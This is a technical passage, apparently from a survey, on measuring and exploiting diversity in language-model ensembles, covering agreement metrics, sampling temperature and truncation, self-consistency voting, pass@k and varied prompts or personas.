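Goel and colleagues work through an example with two questions, each with two options. The first model gives the options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the first question, and 0.8 and 0.2 on the second. The second model gives 0.7 and 0.3, then 0.6 and 0.4. The correct answer is the first option on the first question and the second option on the second. Observed agreement is 0.61, each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, and chance agreement is 0.505. CAPA is therefore (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.21. Both models favour the first option each time, so they would be identical under a metric based only on right and wrong answers.

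CAPA runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 for independent models. If only the chosen answers are available, each chosen option gets a probability of 1. Suppose our pair with accuracies of 0.70 and 0.60 answers four-option questions. CAPA is 0.26 if they choose the same wrong option on half the questions that both get wrong, and 0.07 if they never do. φadj is 0.44 in both cases.

CAPA still counts shared difficulty as similarity because it calculates chance agreement from one average per model across all questions. It also gives an unsure model a low similarity score when the model is compared with itself. The model in the previous section's shared-difficulty example has a CAPA of 0.375 with itself, the same as the error correlation between its samples.

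### Comparing probabilities

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two members' probability distributions directly. If m is the average of the distributions p₁ and p₂, then

JSD = H(m) − ½H(p₁) − ½H(p₂)

where H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads over the options. JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common. Repeated samples from one model on one prompt come from the same distribution, so the divergence is 0 however much the sampled answers vary.

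Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) can differ greatly from disagreement in votes, as two examples from Goel and colleagues show. Members with probabilities of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) favour different options, but their JSD is only 0.0003. Members with (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) favour the same option, but their JSD is 0.27. The difference between the members in the second pair affects an average of probabilities but not a majority vote.

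JSD also falls as two models get more accurate, because both put more probability on the right options. Goel and colleagues say that correcting for this while keeping the measure's other properties is an open problem. Many commercial models also do not expose their probabilities. Researchers can estimate them by sampling each model repeatedly and counting how often it gives each answer, but small samples exaggerate the divergence, and a single answer from each model always gives a JSD of 0 or 1.

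### Comparing texts

Free text has no fixed options to compare. One solution is to use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists, a and b, is cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which ranges from −1 to 1. For example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8. Two texts on the same subject often score high even if they reach opposite conclusions.

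Another solution is to group answers with the same meaning into semantic clusters and take the entropy of the clusters' shares. Raising e to that entropy (with natural logarithms) gives an effective number of meanings, between 1 and the number of answers. If eight of ten answers mean one thing and the other two each mean something else, the effective number is about 1.9. The result depends on how strictly "the same meaning" is defined, since a strict enough rule will count every rephrasing as a new meaning.

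The *Vendi score* needs no such line. In Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues (2026), *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, it measures how varied different models' readings of psychotherapy cases are. To calculate it, put the similarities between all n texts in an n-by-n table, divide every entry by n, and find the table's eigenvalues λ. These sum to 1 and describe how the texts spread over independent directions. Then

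Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The score is 1 when all the texts are identical and n when no two have anything in common. For two texts with a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9 and (1 − 0.8)/2 = 0.1, so the pair counts as about 1.38 distinct texts.

Scores are only loosely comparable across panels of different sizes, although Vega-Barbas and colleagues say that a value means the same whatever the size. Sixteen texts with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair, for example, score 2.69. A score also needs a baseline. The sixteen models that Vega-Barbas and colleagues tested averaged 1.69, which is hard to interpret without knowing that repeated runs of a single model scored 1.43.

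Broken text also raises measured diversity. When Vega-Barbas and colleagues looked at the outputs furthest from the rest, they found fragments from provider errors, long runs of repeated characters, loops and text in the wrong language. They removed 78 of 7,160 outputs, about 1%, with a filter that did not use each output's distance from the others. Removing them cut the variance in distance not explained by model or case by more than 90%.

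### The effective channel count

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, proposed K*, the effective channel count, to estimate how many independent lines of evidence an ensemble contains without using correct answers. They embed each member's full output, including its reasoning, and build the table of cosine similarities. They divide the table by the sum of its diagonal, which is n, and compute

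K* = 2^H, where H = −Σ λ log₂ λ

This is the Vendi score for cosine similarities, since changing the base of the logarithm and the exponential together doesn't change the result. K* therefore also ranges from 1 to n.

Without an answer key, K* doesn't show whether the unusual outputs are correct. Suppose three members write nearly the same solution and a fourth takes another route. K* is the same whether the fourth is the only member that is right or the only one that is wrong, but a majority vote fails in the first case and succeeds in the second. K* can also miss disagreement about the answer, because it stays close to 1 when two solutions differ only in the last digit. Two solutions that share no steps may still reach the same answer. On one set of science questions, Yang and colleagues found that using personas raised K* more than mixing models did but raised accuracy less.

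Using an answer key, they computed K* separately for the correct and incorrect outputs. In most accurate ensembles, K* was higher among the correct outputs, which they take as a sign that varied correct reasoning helps. Part of the difference may arise because an accurate ensemble has more correct outputs than incorrect ones, and K* tends to rise with the number of texts.

### Internal representations

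Anyone with access to the models' weights can also compare their activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to an answer. A common measure is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. Put each model's activations in a table with one row per question, subtract the mean from every column, and call the results X and Y. Then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

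where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. If each model has a single activation, with values of −1, 0 and 1 on three questions in one model and −1, 1 and 0 in the other, CKA is 1² / (2 × 2) = 0.25.

Goel and colleagues cite an argument that models with similar internal mechanisms make similar mistakes. High CKA is weaker evidence of similar mistakes than similar mechanisms would be, because two models can turn the same activations into different answers. Suppose both models have activations of −1, 0 and 1 on three questions, so that CKA is 1. If one answers yes above −0.5 and the other only above 0.5, they give opposite answers to the middle question. Models with quite different activations can also fail on the same hard question. CKA also compares everything in the activations, much of which may be irrelevant to the questions on which the models'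 errors differ.

### Question difficulty

Hard questions raise the error correlation between members that have nothing else in common, as happened with the independently written programs. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tried to remove this effect with item response theory, a method from educational testing. They give each model j an ability θⱼ and each question i two values. One, dᵢ, is higher for easier questions, and the other, aᵢ, is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

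probability that model j is right on question i = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability.. Subtracting this probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) gives a residual. The metric is the correlation between two models' residuals. Suppose two models that are each 60% accurate overall both fail on a hard question. If we ignore difficulty, both residuals are −0.6, and their product, 0.36, is treated as strong evidence of a link. If the fitted probability for that question is 0.3, both residuals are −0.3 and the product is only 0.09.

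Jo and colleagues applied this to 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face's leaderboard. Correlations shrank sharply once they let question difficulty vary, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Because the difficulty estimates come from the same models' results, the residuals on each question roughly cancel, which pushes their correlations slightly below zero. A slightly negative value is therefore not evidence that models tend to err on different questions.

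I don't think this shows that the models are independent, and neither do Jo and colleagues.

When Jo and colleagues estimated question difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, the correlations among those models fell to the level of noise, because any question they all got wrong was counted as hard. The correlations rose again as other developers' models were added to the fit. More flexible fits account for more of the correlation, and Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough fit can make any pattern of results look independent. In the extreme case, the fit gives each model a probability of 1 of answering correctly on every question it got right and 0 on every question it got wrong.

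*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a self-published briefing that no journal or conference has reviewed, reports a similar contrast. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA was 0.498, and the median residual correlation after an item-response adjustment was −0.018. These are two different statistics, although the briefing's web summary describes them as agreement falling from one value to the other. Only about 4% of the possible model pairs had enough questions in common to be included, and outsiders can't recompute the pair data from the public files. In a separate panel of ten models answering 1,500 new questions, Zinner found a small positive dependence of 0.068 after adjustment.

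Adjusted correlations help explain why members fail together, but they are a poor guide to whether a vote will work. In the shared-difficulty ensemble of the previous section, a perfect adjustment would reduce the error correlation from 0.375 to zero, but the majority vote's accuracy would still fall towards 50% as the ensemble grew.

### Wording and format

The adjustment depends partly on wording. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares estimates for the same questions in different languages. For one set of translated maths problems, the discrimination estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.103 between languages, so a question that separates strong from weak models in German may not do so in Japanese.

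Answer format can create disagreement too. Luo and colleagues asked 18 open models 2,399 multiple-choice questions and read each model's choice from the probabilities of the option labels. They then changed the labels but not the options' wording or order, and the models kept the same option in only 57% of cases. Several of the models were very small, which may have lowered the figure. Even so, two ensemble members whose prompts label the options differently could often disagree for no useful reason.

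Real differences in skill are usually mixed with such effects. In Luo and colleagues' larger dataset, a Phi-3 variant and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 differed by only 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of them was right. This gives 1,072 rescue questions and a φadj of about 0.24. Phi was far better at putting adjectives in order (92% against 56%), and DeepSeek at recognising geometric shapes (56% against 22%). But in Luo and colleagues' statistical model, DeepSeek also has a large penalty on yes-or-no questions, whatever the task, while Phi has almost none. Reading the answers differently might remove some of those rescue questions.

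### Which metrics predict lift

Ali tested how well several metrics predict an ensemble's lift. The table shows what share of the variation in lift among pairs each metric explains, with votes weighted 40:60. The last row is the formula from the previous section, (α − γ)r − γΔ, with the conversion rates from SuperGPQA.

| Predictor | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Forensic investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
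| Raw φ | 0% | 1% | 8% |
| φadj | 67% | 18% | 8% |
| Share of rescue questions | 81% | 32% | 18% |
| Accuracy gap | 56% | 18% | 68% |
| Formula combining rescues and gap | 71% | 28% | 73% |

Raw φ never explained more than 9% of the variance in lift. A low φ can mean that the weaker model has many rescue questions, which helps, or that the two models are far apart in accuracy, which hurts. On the forensic tasks, pairs with a higher φ tended to do better. φadj removes the effect of the accuracy gap. It predicted lift well on SuperGPQA but failed on the forensic tasks, where the gaps were wide. No measure predicted lift well on GPQA Diamond, where the small number of questions makes the lifts noisy.

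The combined formula was the most dependable of these, but it was better at ranking pairs than at predicting how much they gain. On GPQA Diamond its typical error was 1.9 points, slightly worse than the 1.7 from assuming that no pair gains anything. Measuring lift directly works better. With two samples per model, Ali's ranking of the SuperGPQA pairs by their actual pooled votes had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full 24-sample result, compared with 0.73 for the formula. This test was a little easy because the two samples were among the 24. With one sample per model, a 40:60 vote always follows the stronger model, so only the formula is available.

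Ali compared only metrics that need an answer key, so these results are not evidence about JSD, CKA or the Vendi score. The choices in the next table are based on what each metric compares and how it misleads.

| Source of difference | Task | Suitable metric | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated samples | One right answer | Error correlation between samples; shares of each final answer | JSD is always 0 here |
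| Prompts and personas | Multiple choice | JSD between answer distributions; rescue and damage questions | Same option labels and order in every prompt |
| Different models | One right answer | φadj together with the accuracy gap | Direct measurement of lift, if samples allow |
| Different models, to look for shared origins | Multiple choice | Rate of same wrong option; CAPA; difficulty-adjusted correlation | Tempting wrong options; which models the fit includes |
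| Specialised training | One right answer | Rescue and damage questions, counted by topic | CKA can show changed activations, not changed errors |
| Any | Numerical forecasts | Spread around the average forecast | Members' own errors |
| Any | Open-ended text | Vendi score or semantic clusters | Broken outputs; a resampled single model as baseline |
| Any | No answer key | K* | Shows how varied the outputs are, not whether they are right |

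## Decoding diversity: many samples from one model

Sampling one model repeatedly produces an ensemble without a second model, further training or a list of roles. How much the samples disagree depends on the sampling settings and on how concentrated the model's probability is on one answer.

### Reshaping the token distribution

Dividing the raw scores by a temperature T has the same effect as raising every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. For example, suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 2, we take the square roots, which are 0.84, 0.50 and 0.22, and rescale them to 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The first token goes from 14 times as likely as the third to less than four times.

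Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and most of them would be wrong at any given point. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) called this tail of unlikely tokens unreliable and proposed cutting it off. Its method, nucleus sampling (or top-p), keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen p, sets the rest to zero and rescales. Min-p, from *Turning Up the Heat* (2024), instead keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. The table applies both filters after the temperature, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. The two filters give the same result in the table, with p at 0.9 and a min-p fraction of 0.1.

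| Setting | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no filter | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 1, either filter | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Temperature 2, no filter | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Temperature 2, either filter | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Nucleus sampling and min-p can keep very different sets of tokens when the tail is long. Suppose the top token has a probability of 0.95 and 5,000 others share the remaining 0.05 equally. At a temperature of 2, the top token falls to about 0.06 and the tail rises to 0.94. Nucleus sampling must then keep thousands of tail tokens to reach a total probability of 0.9. Min-p keeps none of them, because each is still far below a tenth of the top token's probability. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) reports a similar result in a creative-writing test at a temperature of 10, where nucleus sampling collapsed and min-p largely held up.

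These settings act on tokens, but the aggregator combines answers. If every token in a long piece of reasoning has a 0.1% chance of departing from the most probable path, only about one run in 150 is still on that path after 5,000 tokens. But many departures only change the wording, and the runs still reach the same answer.

When the answers differ, they seem to diverge during the reasoning. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled Qwen2.5-7B 64 times on each of 198 graduate-level science questions and recorded how strongly the model preferred the option letter it gave. In samples that contradicted the majority, the model typically still preferred its chosen letter by odds of at least 780 million to one. Bahuguna infers that the model had settled on an answer before it reached the letter.

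### Where a large vote ends up

Because samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, each answer's share of the vote approaches its probability as their number grows, and the winner approaches the modal answer. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) gives a guarantee for how fast. If the modal answer leads the runner-up by a probability margin γ and there are A possible answers, a vote of K samples returns the modal answer with probability of at least

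1 − (A − 1) e^(−Kγ²/2)

With four options and a margin γ of 0.2, 300 samples guarantee at least a 99.3% chance that the vote picks the model's most probable answer. The bound is loose, and far fewer samples are usually enough. But the required number is proportional to 1/γ², so a margin of 0.02 needs a hundred times as many samples for the same guarantee.

This argument holds even when the modal answer is wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) shows that on such a question, if the right answer has some chance of appearing, the vote's accuracy falls to zero as samples accumulate, while the chance that at least one sample is right rises to one.

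The distribution of a model's errors, as well as their number, affects whether its most common answer is right. For the model that succeeds with probability 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the rest, the accuracy of a large vote tends to 50% on yes-or-no questions, where every error is the same wrong answer. If the hard questions instead have seven equally likely wrong answers, each has a probability of 0.1, so the right answer wins with 0.3 and accuracy tends to 100%. Even with three samples and ties broken at random, accuracy is 59% in the first case and 66% in the second.

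Sampling therefore removes random error, which varies from run to run, but leaves systematic error, which occurs on questions where the model's most common answer is wrong.

A record of which samples were correct is not always enough to determine the outcome of a vote. If one sample in three is correct, the vote fails when the two wrong samples give the same answer and ties when they give different ones. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) argues that evaluation logs with only correctness labels are generally not enough to determine the vote's accuracy or the benefit of adding votes.

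A large majority is not necessarily a sign of a correct answer. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that the winner's share of the samples converges to the probability of the model's most likely answer, whether or not that answer is right. It also proves that small samples exaggerate this share on average. If a model is split evenly between two answers, for example, the winner among three samples has an average share of 75% rather than 50%.

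Agreement among samples can be a weak sign that an answer is correct, as Bahuguna's data show. When at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, their answer was right 52.5% of the time. For Llama-3-8B, the figure was 28.6%, close to guessing among four options. A rule that accepted the early samples' answer when they agreed, and otherwise took the full vote, did no better than always taking the full vote.

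In the same data, a vote over 64 samples raised Qwen's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but lowered it on 56.6% of the questions. The average rose because many of the losses were small and a few of the gains were large. A question that the model gets right 10% of the time can lose only ten points, while one at 40% can gain sixty if the model's errors are scattered across different answers. The models are also small and do not produce the long reasoning of newer ones, and the questions were written to have plausible wrong options. I expect a stronger model would lose accuracy on fewer questions, though the mechanism would be the same.

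### Self-consistency and coverage

Voting over samples became a standard method after *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei et al., 2022) tested it on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues drew 40 samples per question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%, and that of the much smaller UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task of joining the last letters of words, UL2-20B scored 0% with both methods.

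They hypothesized that there may be many ways to reason to the correct answer, while faulty reasoning is less likely to reach the same wrong one. Wrong answers can vary widely when the answer can be any number. They also tried weighting each vote by the probability PaLM gave to the text, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%, no better than counting votes equally. The model gave its right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

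Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, studied how often at least one sample is right, which they call coverage and which equals the oracle accuracy of a homogeneous ensemble. For a budget of k samples it is also known as pass@k. Estimating it from only k samples is noisy, so they drew a larger number N, counted the C correct ones, and computed for each question the chance that a random k of them include a correct one:

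pass@k = 1 − (N−C choose k) / (N choose k)

With two correct samples out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

Coverage kept rising as the number of samples grew by several orders of magnitude. On competition-style maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the best result from majority voting or a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. Nearly all the extra correct answers were too rare for either method to find.

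The gains were usable on tasks where software can check the answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, when each project's own tests were used to select the fix. With five attempts per issue, it solved 29.6% at under a third of the cost of a single attempt by GPT-4o, which solved 24.0%.

High coverage doesn't always mean that a model can solve the problems. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, got 0.27% of the maths problems right with one sample and 57% with 10,000. Many of those correct answers are probably lucky guesses, since the check covered only the final answer. On programming contests, where guessing is much harder, all eight Pythia models scored zero even with 10,000 attempts.

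### The gap in reasoning models

The gap in accuracy between the vote and the ceiling is much smaller for newer models trained to reason at length. In *Funnel of Thoughts*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) drew 32 samples per problem from six open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

| Problems | One sample | Vote of 32 | At least one of 32 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (hard competition maths) | 60.7% | 75.0% | 83.1% |
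| AMC 2023 and MATH500 (easier) | 93.8% | 96.5% | 99.1% |

On the AIME problems, the vote captured 14.3 of the 22.4 points available, or about 64%. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) calls the remaining gap headroom, meaning questions where at least one sample has the right answer but the vote doesn't select it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is unlikely in 32 tries and wrong answers can spread across many values. A vote would probably do worse on multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option.

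More variety among the samples does not always help the vote. Park and colleagues also ran Slim-SC, an earlier method that saves computation by abandoning samples whose reasoning resembles another sample's. On AIME 2025 it lowered the average accuracy of the vote from 69.4% to 61.7%. Similar samples are often correct, so abandoning them removes votes for the right answer. Park and colleagues' own method abandons samples with many hesitation words, such as "Wait" and "perhaps", which are more common in failed attempts. It matched the full vote across the four benchmarks with about half the computation spent on attention, the part of the network whose computation grows fastest with length.

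Selecting samples for variety raises oracle accuracy, the share of questions on which at least one sample is right. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, drew ten samples and kept five with as many different answers as possible. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, oracle accuracy was 91%, against 79% for five random samples. But the gain comes mainly from drawing twice as many samples. When the ten samples contain five or fewer distinct answers, a selection that keeps one of each has the same oracle accuracy as the full ten. Keeping one of each answer also discards the counts needed for a vote.

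### How later training narrows the samples

Preference tuning (training towards higher-rated responses) and reinforcement learning on checkable problems both raise the probability of some outputs and lower that of others. The usual objective is average reward, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising it can leave much of the probability on single outputs. If a problem has two valid solutions, a model that always writes the first earns the same reward as one that alternates between them, so the objective gives the model no incentive to keep producing the second.

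Zhu and colleagues cite several earlier papers that found less variety after such training. Their own samples, drawn at a temperature of 1.0, also vary little. Five answers from the Qwen model included 1.45 distinct answers on average, and five from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct included 1.92. They tested only the tuned versions, so the low variety may be partly due to questions that are easy for the models.

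The most discussed evidence comes from a 2025 experiment by Yue and colleagues, which *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) summarises. They compared pass@k before and after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. As k grew, the original model eventually overtook the trained one. This can happen if, to use invented numbers, the original model has a 0.2 chance of solving each question, and training raises that chance to 0.9 on 70% of questions but lowers it to 0.001 on the other 30%.

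| Samples | Original model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 63% |
| 8 | 83% | 70% |
| 32 | 99.9% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Researchers disagree about whether training removes solutions or only makes them rarer, and a crossover like this one fits both readings. The lost solutions seem to be gone at 32 samples but have all reappeared by 10,000. Training alone cannot remove a solution, because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never returns exactly zero. Truncation can remove one, because once training has pushed a necessary token below the nucleus or min-p cut-off, no number of samples will produce it. The distinction hardly matters to someone running 32 samples, who will usually miss a solution that appears once in a thousand anyway.

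Voting loses much less from narrowing than a perfect selector does. In the example, a large vote over the trained model's samples gets about 70% of questions right if its errors gather on one answer. The same vote over the original model's samples gets anything from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the errors gather on one answer or scatter across many. Training of this kind moves probability onto the model's favourite answer, which raises single-sample accuracy, so voting adds less. Some variation clearly remains after training, since Park and colleagues' models gained 14 points from voting on the AIME problems.

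Several proposed remedies change what training rewards. Pass@k training, a method from 2025, rewards a group of k samples if any of them is correct. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) gives the formulas. With N samples of which M are wrong, the expected reward of a random group is

R = 1 − (M choose k) / (N choose k)

and each correct sample receives a push of (1 − R) / √(R(1 − R)). Take eight samples and groups of four. If only one sample is correct, R is 0.5 and the push is 1. If four are correct, it falls to 0.12, whereas ordinary training (k = 1) would still push with a strength of 1. If five or more are correct, every group contains a correct sample and the push disappears. Training thus stops sharpening the model on questions it already solves fairly often.

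*Reaching Beyond the Mode* proposes training models on distributions of answers instead, and *F-GRPO* (2026) aims to keep models from forgetting rare correct solutions. A remedy that raises pass@k is useful mainly when there is a way to recognise the right answer. Voting improves only if the remedy also changes which answer is most common.

### When a higher temperature helps

Raising the temperature makes each member less reliable but gives the aggregator more variation to cancel. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (Niimi, 2025) measured both effects on a small scale. Five members, all using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicted the star ratings of 1,000 restaurant reviews, and the ensemble took the median. Each member had its own random seed and its own example review in the prompt. In one version, Niimi drew the examples at random. In the other, an algorithm grouped the available reviews into five clusters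 by content and supplied the review nearest the centre of each.

The scores below are macro-F1, the average of separate scores for each of the five star ratings. Each rating's score balances missed and false predictions, and rare ratings count as much as common ones in the average.

| Examples | Temperature | Average member | Best member | Ensemble | Ensemble minus best member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
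| Representative | 0.8 | 0.537 | 0.592 | 0.557 | −0.035 |
| Representative | 1.5 | 0.485 | 0.623 | 0.636 | +0.013 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.535 | 0.591 | 0.596 | +0.005 |
| Random | 1.5 | 0.446 | 0.550 | 0.591 | +0.041 |

The higher temperature lowered the average member's score in both versions. With representative examples, taking the median more than made up for this, and the ensemble's score rose from 0.557 to 0.636. With random examples, the ensemble roughly broke even, going from 0.596 to 0.591. The higher-temperature ensemble with random examples still had the largest lift over its best member, 0.041, because its members had become worse and the best of them was easier to beat. Lift alone can therefore make a temperature change look useful when the ensemble is no more accurate than before.

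Niimi suggests that representative examples keep the members pointing in the same direction, so the median can discard the outliers. That fits the theory, since a median cancels errors that fall on both sides of the true rating but keeps errors that all fall on one side. But the members' scores at 1.5 are strange. With representative examples, the second member's accuracy rose from 69.5% to 75.6%, while the fourth member's fell from 72.8% to 27.5%. Chance alone should move accuracy on 1,000 reviews by only a few points. The fourth member was also the weakest at 1.5 with random examples, and both versions used the same seeds. If the software restarted from the same seed for every review, each member would have repeated one draw a thousand times, giving it a constant bias instead of random variation. The experiment used only one seed per member, so it cannot rule this out.

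The result is better evidence that a median can be robust to one very bad member than that 1.5 is a good temperature. It also doesn't isolate the effect of sampling, because the members' prompts contained different examples, which caused some of the disagreement.

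## Prompt-level diversity: roles, personas and varied instructions

Changing the prompt can change which answer a model is most likely to give, while drawing more samples from the same prompt cannot. It also requires no second model or further training. Designers usually vary the prompt by giving each member of the ensemble a role, but "role" can mean several quite different changes to that prompt.

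### Four kinds of prompt change

| Change | Example | What it adds to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Identity persona | "Your name is Yumi"; "You are a mother" | Facts about a character, usually irrelevant to the task |
| Expert role | "You are an expert in abstract algebra" | The name of a field of knowledge, without the knowledge |
| Assigned stance | "Argue against the proposed answer" | A side to take |
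| Method or examples | "Work backwards from a hypothetical answer" | Steps to follow or cases to imitate |

Changing the method is the most direct of these because it alters the steps the model writes before it answers, and the answer depends on those steps. Niimi's restaurant-review study, which gave each member a different example in its prompt, also belongs in this row. An assigned stance is a special case because it partly fixes the output in advance. A member told to argue for option B will do so whether or not B is right, so its vote is no evidence for B. Its arguments may still help an aggregator that reads them.

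Researchers have often mixed these changes together. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve task performance. The personas included doctors, software developers, a devil's advocate and a coin, which was used for a task about coin flips. Some of the papers had no control without a persona, so we can't separate the persona's effect from the effects of the rest of the system.

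### Same weights, different answers

Every prompt draws on the same weights, but each produces its own probabilities over the answers. Let p(a | x, w) be the chance that the model gives answer a to question x under prompt w. If an ensemble samples m prompts equally often, the share of the vote for a approaches

(1/m) Σᵢ p(a | x, wᵢ)

Adding a second prompt can change the result of a large majority vote from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, just as adding a second model can. If the default prompt answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability 0.35, drawing half the votes from a second prompt with probability 0.75 raises the average to 0.55, which makes the majority answer right instead of wrong.

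Mixing prompts also tends to lower error correlation, almost regardless of what the prompts contain. Members with different prompts still answer independently once the question is fixed. The covariance between their scores is therefore the covariance, across questions, between their chances of being right. Since a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations,

ρ₁₂ ≤ √(ρ₁ρ₂)

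where ρ₁₂ is the error correlation between the two prompts, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between repeated samples from each prompt alone. If ρ₁ and ρ₂ are both 0.5, the correlation between the prompts is at most 0.5, and it only gets that high if both find the same questions hard to exactly the same degree. Even an instruction with no bearing on the task will usually lower it a little. A fall in correlation is therefore weak evidence that a set of prompts is any good.

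### Eight templates on twelve benchmarks

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured both the fall in correlation and the effect on the vote in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*. They ran five open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on 12 benchmarks. For each of the 60 model-benchmark pairs, they compared eight samples from a single prompt with one sample from each of eight templates. The maths templates included instructions to write equations, estimate before solving, work backwards, and substitute the answer back into the problem.

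The estimated correlation fell in 55 of the 60 combinations, by an average of 16% of its original value. In 37 of them the confidence interval lay entirely below zero. The median fall ranged from 5% on commonsense tasks to 25% on question answering. The largest exception was Qwen2.5-0.5B, whose correlation rose by 90% on a benchmark with two options per question. The model was guessing, and the templates pushed its guesses towards option B, which it chose 77% of the time.

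Accuracy did not rise to match. With eight templates, the vote's accuracy rose by 0.8 points on code and fell by 0.1 to 1.9 points in the other five domains. The average loss over all 60 combinations was about 0.8 points. Yu and colleagues present the templates as a way to probe correlation and do not claim that they improve accuracy. Results varied widely between combinations, as four of them show.

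| Model and benchmark | Average member, one prompt → eight | Error correlation | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA (questions about several passages) | 50.9% → 50.6% | 0.59 → 0.37 | 51.0% → 54.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GSM8K | 80.5% → 73.3% | 0.45 → 0.22 | 83.9% → about 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 75.1% → 69.0% | 0.52 → 0.36 | 78.1% → about 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DROP (counting and arithmetic on passages) | 56.0% → 64.8% | 0.76 → 0.43 | 54.6% → about 69% |

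On HotpotQA, the members were as accurate as before and the vote gained almost four points, which is the result advocates of varied prompts hope for. On GSM8K, the templates made both models' members much less accurate. Halving the correlation roughly offset this loss for Qwen, but Llama's vote still lost between four and five points, even though its effective number of members rose from 1.7 to 2.3. The gain on DROP is the largest of the four, but the average member also improved by nearly nine points, so much of the gain probably came from replacing a poor default prompt. Each combination used 100 questions per random seed, with three or five seeds, so a difference of a few points in one row could be noise.

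The scoring rule may also understate the benefit. Yu and colleagues counted a vote as right only when more than half of the eight answers were correct, with half credit for exactly four. In an ordinary vote, where the most common answer wins, three correct answers can be enough if the five wrong ones differ from each other. If the templates scatter wrong answers more than resampling does, an ordinary vote would favour them more than this rule does. The two rules are identical on yes-or-no questions.

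Giving the weaker templates less weight could recover some of the loss. In the seven combinations where the templates differed most in accuracy, weighting each template's vote by its accuracy scored 4.4 points higher on average than weighting the votes equally. Yu and colleagues calculated those weights on the test questions themselves, so the real gain would be smaller.

### When a second prompt costs more than it adds

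An invented example illustrates the trade-off. On a set of yes-or-no questions, prompt A has a 0.9 chance of being right on 80% of the questions and a 0.3 chance on the other 20%. Its accuracy is 78%, and two samples from it have an error correlation of 0.34. Prompt B has a 0.6 chance of being right on every question. Because B is equally accurate on both groups of questions, its errors are uncorrelated with A's.

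Three samples from A give the right majority on 97.2% of the easy questions and 21.6% of the hard ones, or 82.1% overall. Now replace one of the three with a sample from B. The majority is right if both A samples are right, or if exactly one is and B agrees with it:

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

This comes to 91.8% on the easy questions and 34.2% on the hard ones.

| Ensemble | Average member | Average correlation | Effective number | Vote |
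|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three samples from A | 78% | 0.34 | 1.79 | **82.1%** |
| Two from A, one from B | 72% | 0.11 | 2.45 | **80.3%** |

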